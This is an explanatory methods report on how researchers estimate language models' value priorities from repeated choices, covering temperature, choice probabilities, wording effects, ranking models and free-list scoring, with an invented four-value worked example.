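# Measuring value priorities in language models from repeated choices

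## Values, choices and randomness in a language model's answers

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People ask these models for advice and let them act on their behalf, and the answers often have to favour one value over another. For example, a frank reply may hurt someone, and a rule that treats everyone alike may override what one person wants. A value priority is a tendency, under stated conditions, to favour one value over another when an answer cannot fully serve both. Researchers measure value priorities by asking a model many questions, counting its choices and fitting a scale to the counts.

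Choices need to be counted over repeated trials because a model can answer the same question differently each time. It may pick honesty when asked whether honesty or autonomy matters more, then pick autonomy when asked the identical question in a new conversation. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured how often this happens with everyday moral questions. They gave four models 2,939 posts, three times each, from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask who was at fault. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times on 96.1% of the posts and DeepSeek V3 on 86.6%, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-72B in between. All four are much older than the strongest models of December 2026, and the sampling setting kept their answers fairly consistent.

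### How a model produces an answer

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, parts of words, characters or numbers from a fixed vocabulary. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes how all language models generate text. For a given input, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. A sampling procedure draws one token from this distribution, the program appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats. The variation that a user sees comes mainly from this draw.

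Temperature is the setting that governs how closely the draw follows the underlying probabilities. If the model gives token *i* a raw score *z<sub>i</sub>*, then at temperature *T* the probability of drawing it is

p<sub>i</sub> = exp(z<sub>i</sub>/T) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(z<sub>j</sub>/T).

Suppose the tokens "1" and "2" stand for two values, and at temperature 1 the model gives "1" twice the probability of "2". At temperature T, the odds of "1" over "2" are then 2 raised to the power 1/T. At temperature 0.5 the odds are 4 to 1, so "1" comes up 80% of the time instead of 67%. At temperature 2 its share falls to 59%. Temperature changes how often each token appears but not which one is more likely, so a reported frequency means little without the temperature used.

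Setting the temperature to 0 makes the program take the most likely token at every step. This hides the model's uncertainty without removing it, as Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. A model that gives "honesty" a 51% probability and a model that gives it 99% both print "honesty" every time. In practice, the setting also does not guarantee identical answers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial services still return varying text at temperature 0, and Messing cites work in which such technical variation alone gave accuracy scores a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points.

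Experimenters cannot choose the temperature for some of the newest models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, developers should leave the temperature out of their requests. They also cannot switch off the model's reasoning, and the model determines when and how much it reasons. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) add that the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 can return an error when a request sets a temperature. Measurements of these models therefore describe them at the sampling setting the company has chosen, which is another reason to record the exact model and the date.

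### Choice probabilities

The quantity to measure is the probability that a model picks one item over another for a given prompt and sampling setting. There are two ways to get this choice probability.

Repeated sampling means asking a question many times and counting the answers. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, did this with seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each of their four tasks had 50 items, and the model had to pick one item from each of the task's 1,225 pairs. They showed each pair in both orders and under four wordings, labelled the options with random letters, and sampled several answers per condition at the model's default temperature. If a model reasoned first, they recorded only its choice after the reasoning, and they discarded replies that named neither option. If a model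 picks item *i* over item *j* in *a<sub>ij</sub>* of the usable replies and *j* over *i* in *a<sub>ji</sub>*, the estimated probability that it chooses *i* is a<sub>ij</sub> / (a<sub>ij</sub> + a<sub>ji</sub>).

If a model gives *n* independent answers under one fixed prompt and its true choice probability is *p*, the standard error of the estimated proportion is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.667, that is 0.094 after 25 answers, 0.047 after 100 and 0.024 after 400. Halving the error takes four times as many answers, so the number of queries grows quickly. The design of Chawla and colleagues already requires 9,800 queries per model and task with a single answer per condition.

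Reading the model's token probabilities directly, before a token is drawn, takes fewer queries than sampling repeated answers. Wasson and colleagues showed five models pairs of one-sentence moral violations, labelled 1 and 2, and told them to reply only with the number of the worse one. They took the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the first token of the reply and divided each by their sum. This gives a choice probability from a single query per pair and order, so 252 queries covered the whole design for one model. Dividing by the sum discards the probability of all other tokens, which was small. The two labels together held 0.9999 of the probability for GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2, 0.989 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.984 for Llama 4 Maverick, all queried between January and April 2026.

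A probability reading is also less noisy than a yes-or-no outcome. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two when they have the same mean μ. A yes-or-no outcome has variance μ(1 − μ). A reading *Q* lies between 0 and 1, so Q² is never larger than Q, and the variance of Q is at most μ(1 − μ). Readings may still vary, though. Wasson and colleagues expect an identical prompt to return identical values on every trial, but the evidence that *Joint Estimation* draws on shows token probabilities fluctuating between runs. Repeating a few readings is an easy way to check for this variation.

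A more serious concern is that the first token may not express the model's choice at all. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways this can happen. The reply may open with something other than a label ("I believe the answer is A"), or with a token that only looks like one, as when "A possible answer could be C" begins with "A". *My Answer is C* (2024) found that the first-token choice of Llama2-7b-Chat differed from its written answer on 51.4% of the questions in one test of general knowledge. That model is old and small, and in the newer experiment nearly all the probability fell on "1" and "2", which all but rules out the first problem there. The second is less likely with numerals than with the letter A, because "A" is also a common first word in a sentence. Still, anyone who uses first-token readings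 should compare a sample of them with written answers.

For models that reason before answering, the method breaks down for a deeper reason. Write *r* for one possible piece of reasoning. The probability of choosing A is then

P(A) = Σ<sub>r</sub> P(r) · P(A | r),

an average over every line of reasoning the model might produce. Reading the token probabilities after one such text gives only P(A | r) for that text, and this may sit close to 0 or 1 because the reasoning has already settled the matter. Reading them before any reasoning measures a different behaviour. Wasson and colleagues accordingly switched reasoning off, and they left out Anthropic's Claude, which does not expose token probabilities. Access is patchy elsewhere too. Users in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quote an error message saying that token probabilities are "not supported with reasoning models",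 and according to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a page of its technical reference, the settings a request may use differ between models, particularly newer reasoning models. For most of the strongest models of late 2026, repeated sampling is the practical route.

### Sampling, wording and situation

A choice probability applies to only one prompt, even if it is estimated perfectly. A model's choices can vary for three reasons, which call for different remedies. Sampling variation occurs when repeating the same prompt produces different answers. Wording variation occurs when the answer changes with the phrasing or layout of a question that stays the same in substance. Situation variation occurs when the answer changes because the case itself is different. For example, a model may put honesty before kindness when a patient asks about a diagnosis, but kindness first when a friend asks about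 a haircut.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results allow a rough comparison between sampling noise and the effect of changing the prompt. When they repeated an unedited post, verdicts disagreed 8.3% of the time on average. Trivial edits to the post, such as changing the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is no more than that baseline. Retelling the same conflict from another point of view changed 24.3%, and moving the instructions to another part of the prompt, or asking for the explanation before the verdict, changed about 23%. These larger changes are hard to explain as sampling noise. Removing the instructions altogether changed 55%, but that figure is partly an artefact, because a second model had to translate free advice into one of five verdicts and two human annotators agreed on that translation only 66.1% of the time.

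More samples reduce only the sampling part. Messing gives a formula for the variance of an average score that makes this plain. For one model at one temperature, and with the terms that shrink together merged, it reads

Var = σ²<sub>S</sub>/N + σ²<sub>W</sub>/V + σ²<sub>SW</sub>/(NV) + σ²<sub>R</sub>/(NVR),

where *N* is the number of situations, *V* the number of wordings and *R* the number of repeats of each prompt. The four variances belong to situations, to wordings, to wordings that matter only in particular situations, and to repeats. *R* appears only under the last of them.

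A hypothetical example shows how much variation between wordings matters. In one situation, a model picks honesty over autonomy with an average probability of 0.667, and this probability varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 0.10. The standard error of the estimated average is 0.110 with 100 answers to one wording and 0.100 with 10,000 answers to that wording, but 0.056 with 100 answers spread over ten wordings. An experimenter who collects the 10,000 answers and accounts only for sampling noise will report a standard error of about 0.005, which is too small by a factor of twenty.

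Separating the effect of wording from sampling noise requires asking the model each wording more than once. With one answer per wording, sampling noise can be mistaken for an effect of the wording, an error that *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) finds in most studies of prompting. *Brittlebench* (2026), a test of sensitivity to prompts, runs each prompt once and therefore treats its estimate of the wording effect as an upper bound. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) separates the two on questions about cultural values by asking each question ten times in one wording, and then once in each of 30 wordings at temperature 0. The answers at temperature 0 can misrepresent the size of the wording effect, because a rewording that lowers the probability of one of two answers from 51% to 49% changes the output, while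 one that lowers it from 99% to 60% does not.

The share of variance due to wording depends on the task. In Messing's examples, wording accounted for little of the variance, under 0.5% when models judged whether replies were safe and 2.7% on multiple-choice questions with correct answers. Those wordings all kept the task and the answer format fixed, while van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed the narration and the instructions and asked about matters with no answer key. Messing advises running a small pilot that varies everything to find which factors produce the most variance, then spending the budget on those factors.

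Variation between situations, unlike the other two kinds, may not be error. Wasson and colleagues found that the rankings changed between sets of milder and more serious violations, and they allow that priorities may reasonably depend on the case. Averaging over situations summarizes the rankings, but the result may not match the ranking in any one situation.

### Orderings, scales and a four-value example

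Turning choice probabilities for pairs into a ranking requires, at a minimum, that the choices be transitive, meaning that if A is preferred to B and B to C, then A is preferred to C. Wasson and colleagues illustrate a failure with an imaginary military system that must judge which of three strikes would cause the morally worst collateral damage. Striking target A would make civilians watch soldiers die, striking B would destroy an ally's tanks, and striking C would destroy a religious site. Suppose the system judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. Each judgement may have a sensible justification, but no ranking can contain all three, because no numerical scores for wrongness can satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A).

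When the choices contain no such cycle and every pair has an answer, the items can be given numbers that reproduce their order. These numbers form an ordinal scale, on which only the order has meaning, so 4, 3, 2, 1 and 100, 3, 2, 1 describe the same ranking. On an interval scale, the differences also have meaning. In degrees Celsius, for example, the step from 10 to 20 equals the step from 20 to 30, although the zero point is arbitrary. Value measurements usually aim for an interval scale. A statistical model gives each item a latent score, also called its utility, chosen so that differences between scores account for the choice probabilities. The score is called latent because it is inferred from the pattern of choices and not observed directly.

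From here on, this report uses an invented example with four values of fixed strength: harm avoidance 8, honesty 4, autonomy 2 and fairness 1. The example follows the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing one value over another is the first value's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths.

| Pair (first value against second) | Calculation | Probability of choosing the first |
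|---|---|---|
| Harm avoidance, honesty | 8/12 | 0.667 |
| Honesty, autonomy | 4/6 | 0.667 |
| Autonomy, fairness | 2/3 | 0.667 |
| Harm avoidance, autonomy | 8/10 | 0.800 |
| Honesty, fairness | 4/5 | 0.800 |
| Harm avoidance, fairness | 8/9 | 0.889 |

The latent score in this example is the natural logarithm of the strength, so the scores are 2.079, 1.386, 0.693 and 0. Neighbouring scores differ by 0.693, so each value has the same probability of being chosen over the next one down. Adding the same number to all four scores does not change these probabilities, so fairness's score of 0 does not mean that it is worthless. Harm avoidance's strength of 8 against fairness's 1 means odds of 8 to 1 in a direct choice, not that harm avoidance has eight times the moral weight.

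The scores also depend on the temperature. If each choice is a single token and the table describes choices at temperature 1, halving the temperature squares the strengths to 64, 16, 4 and 1. The model then chooses the stronger of two neighbouring values with probability 0.8, and the strongest value over the weakest with probability 0.985. The order stays the same, but every difference between scores doubles, so scores from two temperatures cannot be compared directly. At temperature 0 the model chooses the stronger value every time, so the choices show only the order of the values.

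Sampling can produce a cycle in a model's answers even when the underlying strengths have none. If a model is asked once about each pair among harm avoidance, honesty and autonomy, its answers form a cycle in one direction with probability 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/5 and in the other with probability 1/3 × 1/3 × 4/5, for a total of 8/45, or about 18%. Because a chooser with perfectly consistent strengths would look inconsistent that often on such triples, serious tests apply transitivity to choice probabilities (stochastic transitivity) rather than to single answers.

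## Deciding what to rank and what the ranking should show

The four values in the invented example had fixed strengths, so nobody had to ask what those strengths meant. In a real measurement, before writing any prompts, the experimenter must decide which claim about the model the ranking should support and which items the model will compare. These decisions determine what to ask the model.

### Four claims about a model and a value

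"This model values honesty" can mean four things, and each needs its own evidence. It can mean that the model describes honesty as important, that it picks honesty in a forced choice, that it acts honestly when honesty conflicts with another value in a task, or that it puts effort into pursuing honesty as a goal.

Asking a model about honesty in several wordings is enough to show that it describes honesty as important. Its answers do not show whether it prioritizes honesty over other values, because a model can describe every value on a list as very important.

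To show that a model picks honesty over kindness, the experimenter has to make the two compete. A forced choice, in which the model must pick one of the options shown, does this if the experimenter repeats it many times with the options in both orders. The resulting ranking may still depend on the question format. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) asked eight models about the same 15 outcomes, such as shutdown or the loss of memory between conversations, in five formats. One format was a forced choice, and others asked for an exchange rate between outcomes or for a prediction of the model's own choice. Three models gave too few usable answers for the main analysis. Among the other five, 87.6% of the variance that distinguished one model's ordering from another's depended on the format. In simulated data with no format effect, that share exceeded 36.5% only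 one time in twenty. These outcomes concern the model's own treatment, and rankings of moral values may depend less on format, but showing that would require comparing forced-choice rankings with rankings from other formats.

To show that a model acts on honesty, the experimenter needs a task that puts honesty in conflict with another value without naming either. For example, the model might write a reference for a likeable employee who missed most deadlines, and a reader who knows the facts would check whether the letter hides the missed deadlines. The model's forced choices do not settle what it will write, because the task has its own instructions and allows responses that a forced choice rules out, such as praising the employee's real strengths without mentioning the deadlines. Models' stated values often differ from their behavior. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) reports that the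 stated values of six models aligned poorly with the actions they selected, and *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap between stated values and written dialogue, even when the models reasoned first.

Choosing between described actions is also different from acting. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, raise this objection to an earlier experiment that told a model it controlled a runaway trolley and treated its answer as a revealed preference. They had 20 models pick one of two tasks and then perform it. The design follows experimental economics, where people who misreport a preference have to accept the result. That reasoning applies fully to models only if performing the less preferred task is worse for them in some way, which is an open question.

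To show that honesty works as a goal, an experimenter has to keep the task fixed, change only what success would bring about, and see whether the model tries harder when success would promote honesty. The evidence is mixed. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) found that the prospect of outcomes they ranked highly did not improve models' writing. However, in an exploratory test, *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found that models retried a failing money transfer more often for recipients they said they liked. The claim that a value works as a goal matters most for safety because, as *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) points out, a model cannot strategically pursue a misaligned goal unless its preferences influence its behaviour.

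Inferring a model's forced choices from what it writes can also fail. A model may write frank references because it was instructed to be frank, yet pick kindness in every forced choice. It is therefore best to decide first how the result will be used. A company that wants honest references needs evidence about the references a model writes, and it can test those directly.

### Words, outcomes and cases

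A value item can be a word that names a value, a described outcome, or a case in which values conflict or someone violates a value. The same pair of values looks quite different in each form.

| Form | Honesty | Kindness |
|---|---|---|
| Words | "Honesty" | "Kindness" |
| Outcomes | People in a town tell half as many lies as before | People in a town do twice as many favours for strangers as before |
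| Case: a friend asks how her wedding speech went, and it was dull | Tell her that it dragged | Tell her that it was lovely |

A model could choose honesty in one row and kindness in another without contradicting itself, since the rows ask different things.

If values are named but not defined, the model has to interpret the names. "Honesty" may mean volunteering unwelcome facts or just not lying, and "kindness" may mean a gentle tone or real help. If kindness means real help, the two may not conflict, because telling a speaker that their speech was dull could help them next time. A choice probability near one half could therefore mean that the model weighs the values equally or that it switches between interpretations.

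Overlapping labels can change which value ranks first when the model picks from a list. Suppose the model names one of the four values in the running example as most important, with probability proportional to strength. Harm avoidance gets 8/15 of the picks, or 53%, and honesty gets 4/15, or 27%. If "preventing injury", "protecting people" and "safety" replace harm avoidance and share its picks equally, each gets 18%, so honesty comes first although the model has not changed. Asking about pairs avoids this vote splitting. But values such as "safety" and "preventing injury" hardly conflict, so a choice between them may reflect little more than the wording.

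Describing outcomes makes the meaning of each value clearer but adds quantities. A model that prefers halving the number of lies in a town to an increase in kindness may choose kindness if lies would fall by only a tenth. The ranking therefore applies to those amounts, not to honesty and kindness in general. A model can also prefer an outcome for reasons unrelated to the value it represents, such as preferring fewer lies because they would mean less fraud. Many outcome studies are not designed to isolate values. For example, Wang and colleagues note that the outcomes in a well-known utility study by Mazeika and colleagues include both receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty.

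Cases of conflict come closest to the definition of a priority, because one value has to give way. Their weakness is uneven severity, which also affects comparisons between separate violations. Suppose a model judges that a doctor who conceals a diagnosis acts worse than a doctor who is curt, with probability 0.8. This seems to put honesty above kindness. Then the experimenter pairs a small lie (the doctor exaggerates how full the clinic is) with a grave unkindness (the doctor mocks a frightened patient), and the probability that the model calls the lie worse drops to 0.4. If the gap in severity is equally large in both pairs, averaging the log odds cancels it:

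(ln(0.8/0.2) + ln(0.4/0.6)) / 2 = 0.49.

This corresponds to a probability of 0.62, a much weaker priority for honesty than 0.8. The assumption of equal gaps needs support, so the experimenter can have people rate how severe each case is. Writing many cases for each value also helps, because the result then depends less on any single case.

### Ready-made lists and lists drawn from text

Many experimenters borrow their items from psychology. The most common source is Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) used it to study six models that are now old. The refined version of the theory has 19 values arranged in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as self-direction and stimulation, are compatible, while values on opposite sides, such as self-direction and conformity, conflict. The standard questionnaire has 57 items,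 three for each value. Each item describes what matters to a person, and respondents rate how much that person is like them from 1 to 6. Researchers then subtract each respondent's average rating from their score for each value, so that someone who rates everything highly does not appear to prioritize everything.

The theory has held up in nearly 100 countries, but that does not show that it describes language models. When Rozen and colleagues gave the models only the questionnaire's basic instructions, the answers did not resemble those of a human population. The resemblance was close when the prompt told the model to answer as a person who emphasizes a particular value. So the circle may describe the people a model can imitate better than it describes the model's default answers.

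Moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues developed, sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Some versions add liberty. Unlike Schwartz's values, which are goals people pursue, the foundations are grounds for judging something wrong, so they suit items that describe violations.

Neither Schwartz's list of values nor the list of moral foundations is well suited to comparing honesty with kindness. In Schwartz's original survey, being honest and being helpful both count as signs of a single value, benevolence, and none of the moral foundations is specifically about honesty. An experimenter who uses a ready-made list will miss conflicts between values that it groups together and conflicts involving values that it omits.

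The psycho-lexical approach starts from language instead of theory. It assumes that people coin words for the differences between individuals that matter socially, so a language's vocabulary should contain its speakers' important values. Researchers traditionally collected value words from dictionaries, removed redundant and obscure ones, had people rate themselves and others on the remaining words, and looked for groups of words whose ratings rose and fell together. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapts these steps to text written by models. One program extracted value-laden expressions from the text, and another named the value behind each. When two names overlapped heavily, the researchers kept the more frequent one. They scored the free-form answers of 33 models, each under 21 prompts that assigned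 it different values, and reduced the scores to five factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality.

The evidence that these factors suit models better than Schwartz's values is modest. On a common index of fit where 1 is perfect, the factors scored 0.68, against 0.56 for Schwartz's four broad groups and 0.23 for ten narrower values, but researchers usually look for at least 0.9. Using the factors to predict which of two models was safer gave 87% accuracy, against 81% for the four groups, but the reported spreads of 9 and 15 points overlap heavily. A ranking of the five factors would also not show which value prevails when two values in the same factor conflict. Equity and empathy, for example, both belong to social responsibility because they rise and fall together across models and prompts, but they can still conflict in a particular decision.

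Existing text can supply dilemmas as well as value words. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) took 5,728 dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums and had GPT-4o name the value behind each option, such as fulfilment for moving to a city and stability for staying in a small town. This produced 2,288 labels, which they merged in stages into four groups. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash then chose between the options, and all three favoured exploration and growth over benevolence and connection.

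The conflicts are realistic because they come from real dilemmas, and two annotators accepted 92% of a sample of the labels. But the stakes aren't balanced across values. If the posts that involve growth tend to describe large gains and small losses, a model will often choose growth even if it doesn't prioritize growth in general. The ranking also depends on the mix of situations, and one forum supplied 54% of the dilemmas.

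### What it takes to have a preference

Philosophers disagree about whether a ranking shows that a model has preferences, even when the items are well chosen and the choices are consistent. Some set of numbers will fit any choices that contain no cycle, and *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) cites the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs for the objection that such representations are easy to obtain. For example, a program that always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet would rank autonomy first, then fairness, harm avoidance and honesty. Its choices would be consistent, and a utility function fitted to some of them could predict the rest. Yet if the experimenter replaced "honesty" with "candour", that value would move from last place to second.

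Ajayi and colleagues therefore require values to extend to new cases. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. They wrote 100 "ladders", each describing an outcome in seven steps from worst to best, and had models compare every step with 30 fixed statements. As the steps improve, the model should choose the ladder's outcome at least as often. Averaged over 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the seven-step curves met this condition. When models compared two steps from the same ladder directly, they identified the better one 97.3% of the time, so misunderstanding the steps does not explain most of the failures.

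However, the 59.5% figure is hard to interpret. One small dip makes a curve fail, even though the difference between some neighbouring steps may not really affect a model's choices. A completely flat curve passes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1%, but its average curve was notably flat, so it may appear coherent partly because the improvements had little effect on its choices.

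*AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes dispositionalism, the view that to desire something is to have a suitable set of dispositions across actual and possible circumstances. Only some versions include dispositions to have conscious experiences. Interpretationism, a related view, holds that an agent has a desire if attributing it helps make the best sense of the agent's behaviour. Wang and colleagues likewise use "preference" for a disposition to choose one thing over another, which lets them set aside whether models are conscious. On the most permissive of these views, having preferences just means making choices that a compact description can predict.

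In the ladder experiment, an equation that used a statement's step on the ladder predicted choices left out of the fitting. Given one trial in which the model picked the ladder's outcome and one in which it did not, the equation assigned the higher probability to the first trial 91.8% of the time, compared with 66.4% when the steps were shuffled. Someone who requires only prediction can call this a preference, while someone who requires the order to hold at every step can deny it. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* considers internal representations as well as dispositions to act, and choices alone cannot settle what a model represents internally.

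The two camps disagree less in practice than in theory. A disposition must also hold beyond a fixed list of questions, so a dispositionalist has reason to doubt that the alphabetical program has preferences. The disagreement is partly about how wide a range of contexts a preference must hold in. Betley and colleagues, for example, attribute values to models without assuming that a model pursues them in every context. The choice of test data therefore matters. Rewording the items would expose the alphabetical program, whereas holding out some pairs of the same items would not.

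## Asking a model to list or rank its values

The most direct way to measure a model's priorities is to ask it to list them in order. In a free list, the model names the values itself. In a fixed-set ranking, the prompt supplies the values and the model orders them. Both designs require the model to place some values above others, while ratings allow it to score every value highly. In *Are We Aligned?*, Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025) had models rate the importance of values such as privacy and fairness in AI systems. Of the eight models they examined most closely, five consistently rated every value very or extremely important.

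Rankings can also be more consistent between models than ratings. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) had several models judge how strongly texts expressed a value, on a scale from −10 to 10. The variance between models' scores for the same text averaged 12.6 when the models gave ratings, but 2.1 when the scores came from rankings. The models were judging texts rather than their own priorities, so this supports ranking as a format, not any particular ranking of values.

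### Free lists

Anthropologists developed free listing in the early 1980s to learn how a group of people understands a topic. *Practical Guidance for Studies Using Freelisting Interviews* (Keddem, Barg and Frasso, 2021) describes the procedure. The interviewer asks for everything that comes to mind in response to a question, records the answers word for word and doesn't limit how many a person can give.

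The experimenter writes a prompt such as "Name your most important values in order, starting with the most important" and sends it many times, each time in a new conversation. The prompt should contain no examples of values, because the model may repeat them. Keddem and colleagues consider 20 interviews enough for people who share a culture, since further lists rarely add new items. But estimating how often a model puts one value above another takes more lists than finding out which values it names. If honesty comes before autonomy in two-thirds of a model's lists, estimating that share with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 90 lists that contain both values.

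Biedma, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Human Norms*, collected free lists from more than 30 models that are now old. They counted each combination of a model and its sampling settings as a respondent. This gave 525 respondents and 43,884 words, which they reduced to 197 distinct value terms. The number of respondents overstates the variety of the sample because it counts the same model more than once. They used the words to build a system of value categories, not to estimate which values each model prioritizes.

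Repeated listing is practical on a much larger scale. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) uses a dataset in which three models each gave their first three associations for each of more than 10,000 words, 100 times per word. Few studies from 2025 or 2026 repeatedly ask a model to list its own values and report how often each order occurs.

### Merging synonyms

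Free lists need cleaning before counting, because different words may stand for the same value. Keddem and colleagues recommend three rounds of cleaning. The first combines grammatical forms of a word, such as "honest" and "honesty", the second combines synonyms, such as "honesty" and "truthfulness", and the third combines related ideas, such as "honesty" and "transparency". The third round takes the most judgement, since "transparency" can mean not hiding the truth or explaining how a decision was made. As with overlapping labels, these decisions can change which value comes first.

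The people who sort the words should not know which model or prompt produced them, and a second person should independently sort at least a sample. *Parental perspectives on children's social learning in four cultures* (Xu, Wood and colleagues, 2026) used a second coder for lists of what children should learn. That coder sorted 10% of the responses and agreed with the first on 85% of them.

A language model can do the sorting too. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) prompts a model to match each named value to the closest entry in a list of 301. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) first groups similar expressions, then has a model name each group with a plain principle, such as "respecting people's choices about their own life" in place of "personal autonomy". In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), a human coder and a model coder shared nine of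 their ten most frequent values. However, the human had seen the model's results before coding the full set, so the two were not fully independent.

Merging can leave the same value on a list twice. In the list "honesty, fairness, justice", the last two words may both count as fairness. Xu and colleagues keep only the first mention, because repeats inflate the score described next.

### Scoring free lists by frequency and position

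The simplest score is the share of lists that name a value, but this ignores order. Smith's salience index, written *S*, combines frequency and position. In a list of *n* values, the value in position *k* scores (n + 1 − k)/n, so the first value scores 1 and the last scores 1/n. A value that is missing from the list scores 0. The index is the average over all *N* lists:

S = (1/N) Σ (n + 1 − k)/n.

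Suppose a model gives these four lists:

1. Harm avoidance, honesty, fairness
2. Honesty, harm avoidance, autonomy, fairness
3. Harm avoidance, fairness
4. Harm avoidance, honesty, autonomy, fairness

| Value | List 1 | List 2 | List 3 | List 4 | Lists naming it | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm avoidance | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.94 |
| Honesty | 0.67 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Fairness | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.33 |
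| Autonomy | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.25 |

Fairness appears on more lists than honesty but always comes last, so it scores lower on the salience index. The index gives only a rough order, because it spaces list positions equally by convention.

The score also depends on the length of the list. Fairness scores 0.50 for coming last on the list of two, but 0.25 for coming last on the lists of four. Asking for a fixed number of values avoids this, although the model may then pad its list or cut it short. *Food Salience and the Nutrition Transition in Kiribati* uses a variant that rescales the scores within each list to add up to 1, which gives items on short lists even more weight. Keddem and colleagues print the formula without the "+ 1", which would give the last value on a list the same score as a value the model never named. Anyone who reports *S* should therefore state the formula they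 used.

Keddem and colleagues suggest deciding which values belong to the model's usual answer by plotting the scores from highest to lowest and looking for where the curve levels off. The values after that point are listed rarely or late.

### Ranking a fixed set

In the second design, the experimenter chooses the values, defines each one briefly and asks the model to rank them all. The values appear in a new random order in each prompt. A program checks that each reply contains every value exactly once, and the experimenter reports how many replies failed. There are no synonyms to merge, and each ranking of *n* values orders all n(n − 1)/2 pairs. But the model cannot name a value that the experimenter left out.

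Yamani and colleagues came close to this design when they asked 23 models, including DeepSeek-V3 and o1-preview, to pick the five most important of twelve values, without ordering the five. Each model answered 50 times at temperature 1, with the options shuffled. Among the eight models they studied more closely, fairness was in the top five in 99% of runs, safety in 98%, transparency in 97%, accountability in 94% and privacy in 88%. Human autonomy came sixth with 12%. These eight were among the most consistent of the 23, so the figures understate how much models vary, and some of the smaller models chose almost at random.

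The drop from 88% to 12% clearly separates the top five values from the rest, but the figures are little help in ordering those five. A model that always ranks fairness first and safety fifth would include both in every run, whereas a full ranking would separate them.

Yamani and colleagues also replaced some of the value names with synonyms, such as "justice" for "fairness", and the top five stayed the same for seven of the eight models. The results were less stable when the models instead rated values for medical, banking, marketing and streaming applications. Performance came out as the most important and safety as the second least important. The rating task changed both the format and the context, so either could explain the difference.

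### Measuring agreement between lists

Kendall's tau, written τ, measures how well two rankings of the same items agree. A pair of items is concordant if both rankings put the same one first, and discordant if they disagree. Then

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (all pairs).

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly reversed ones. For example, "harm avoidance, honesty, autonomy, fairness" and "honesty, harm avoidance, autonomy, fairness" disagree on the order of one of the six pairs of values, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. For more than two lists, the experimenter can average τ over every pair of lists.

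Lists of the top five values usually do not contain the same items. One solution is to treat all the values a list omits as tied for last place and to use a version called tau-b. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) gives its formula:

τ<sub>b</sub> = (C − D) / √((P − T<sub>1</sub>)(P − T<sub>2</sub>)),

where *C* and *D* are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, *P* is the number of all pairs, and *T<sub>1</sub>* and *T<sub>2</sub>* are the numbers of tied pairs in each ranking.

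### The Plackett–Luce model

To know how much agreement to expect from a language model whose priorities never change, an experimenter needs a statistical model of how rankings arise. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, first of the most important value, then of the most important one remaining, and so on.

Turner, van Etten and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling rankings in R*, start from an axiom by the psychologist Duncan Luce. It states that the odds of choosing one item over another do not depend on which other items are available. If each item has a fixed strength α, the odds of *i* over *j* are always α<sub>i</sub>/α<sub>j</sub>. Since the probabilities of all the options in a set must add up to 1, the probability of choosing *i* is its share of the total strength:

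P(i) = α<sub>i</sub> / (sum of the strengths of all available items).

Each chosen item leaves the set, and the rule then applies to the remaining items. The probability of a complete ranking is the product of the probabilities of these choices. With only two items, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model from the running example.

In that example, the strengths of 8, 4, 2 and 1 add up to 15. The model picks harm avoidance first with probability 8/15. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 remain, so it picks honesty next with probability 4/7 and then autonomy with probability 2/3. Fairness takes the last place. The correct full ranking therefore has probability

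8/15 × 4/7 × 2/3 = 64/315 ≈ 0.20.

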